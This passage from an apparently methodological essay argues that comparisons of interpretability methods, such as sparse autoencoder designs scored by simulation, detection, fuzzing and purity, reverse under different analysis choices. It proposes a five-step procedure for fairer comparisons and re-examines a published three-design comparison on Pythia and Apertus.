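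An interpretability comparison with two reference values, two ways to weight features, four text collections and five samples would have 80 versions. Changing the weights takes almost no extra work because the judged passages stay the same, but new text requires new explanations and scores. If method A leads in 60 of the 80 versions, its lead holds under most of these choices, but that doesn't make A 75 percent likely to be better, because the versions share data and some measure different things. Reporting which choices produce the other 20 results would be more informative.

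Which choice appears decisive can depend on how its importance is measured. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) compares ways to measure how much each decision matters. They agreed well on one data set, but on another, which had only three decisions to compare, two of them gave almost exactly opposite results (a correlation of −0.96). Researchers can also influence the outcome by choosing which versions of the analysis to include. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* proposes asking a larger group of people to suggest versions. For interpretability, it would make sense to ask the developers of each rival method.

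### A procedure and a trial

Most of the reversals so far would have been visible to readers if the researchers had taken five steps:

1. State the question precisely enough to determine the weights, such as one vote per feature or one per firing.
2. Fix the population and the reference value before seeing any scores, and report how many items each method loses.
3. Give every method the same chance to tune its settings, on data that the final test doesn't use.
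4. Add a random control for whatever the claim credits, such as the language model's training or the SAE's decoder.
5. Publish the raw scores with their floors and ceilings, and repeat the comparison under every reasonable choice.

The three-design comparison by van der Ben and colleagues is a good trial case because they published so many averages:

| Model and score | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Standard | Highest |
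|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 0.682 | 0.602 | 0.756 | Standard |
| Pythia, detection | 0.657 | 0.678 | 0.658 | Matryoshka |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 0.554 | 0.546 | 0.545 | BatchTopK |
| Pythia, purity | 0.613 | 0.622 | 0.633 | Standard |
| Apertus, simulation | 0.508 | 0.675 | 0.637 | Matryoshka |
| Apertus, detection | 0.700 | 0.619 | 0.618 | BatchTopK |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 0.523 | 0.525 | 0.527 | Standard |
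| Apertus, purity | 0.623 | 0.575 | 0.554 | BatchTopK |

Every design ranks first at least twice. One could use detection scores, where BatchTopK has its clearest lead, to judge which design gives Apertus the most explainable features.

The ranking can depend on which features are counted. The researchers sampled 2,000 BatchTopK features to find about 250 that fired strongly enough to score, so the average describes about one feature in eight. BatchTopK's detection score is 0.700, which is 0.200 above guessing. If the other features count as no better than guessing, this margin falls to 0.025 for the whole dictionary. The standard design scores 0.618, or 0.118 above guessing, so by the same calculation it would overtake BatchTopK if more than about 21 percent of its features were active enough to score. That percentage matters more than the difference between the two scores when comparing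 how much each dictionary delivers as a whole.

The designs were also compared under unequal conditions on Apertus. The standard SAE had about 4,100 active features per token, while the other two had about 160. Since the model's activation vectors have only 4,096 entries, the standard SAE was hardly sparse. Matryoshka had a smaller dictionary than the others and trained on about twice as much text as BatchTopK. Any difference in scores could come from these settings instead of the design. There was also no random control, so the scores don't show how much any of the SAEs learned from the trained model.

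Repeating the comparison is possible in a limited way, because the researchers scored the same BatchTopK SAE again in their other experiments. The next table shows its average minus Matryoshka's on Apertus, using BatchTopK's score from three experiments with the same text collection, explaining model and judge:

| Source of BatchTopK's score | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
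| Test of designs | −0.167 | 0.081 | −0.002 | 0.048 |
| Test of wording | −0.183 | 0.084 | 0.001 | 0.054 |
| Test of explaining models | −0.003 | −0.002 | −0.005 | −0.011 |

With the scores from the last experiment, BatchTopK's leads on detection and purity disappear, and so does its large deficit on simulation. This may be because the experiments included different features. On Apertus, about half of the active features had fewer than ten activating passages, so a run that left those out would score a different set of features. Detection scores varied only a third as much between features in the last experiment as in the other two, which fits this explanation.

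Readers therefore can't use the published numbers to rank the three designs on Apertus, even on one score. To rank them, researchers would have to train all three with the same dictionary size, L0 and amount of text, apply the same rule for including features, and score every design on each of the five samples.
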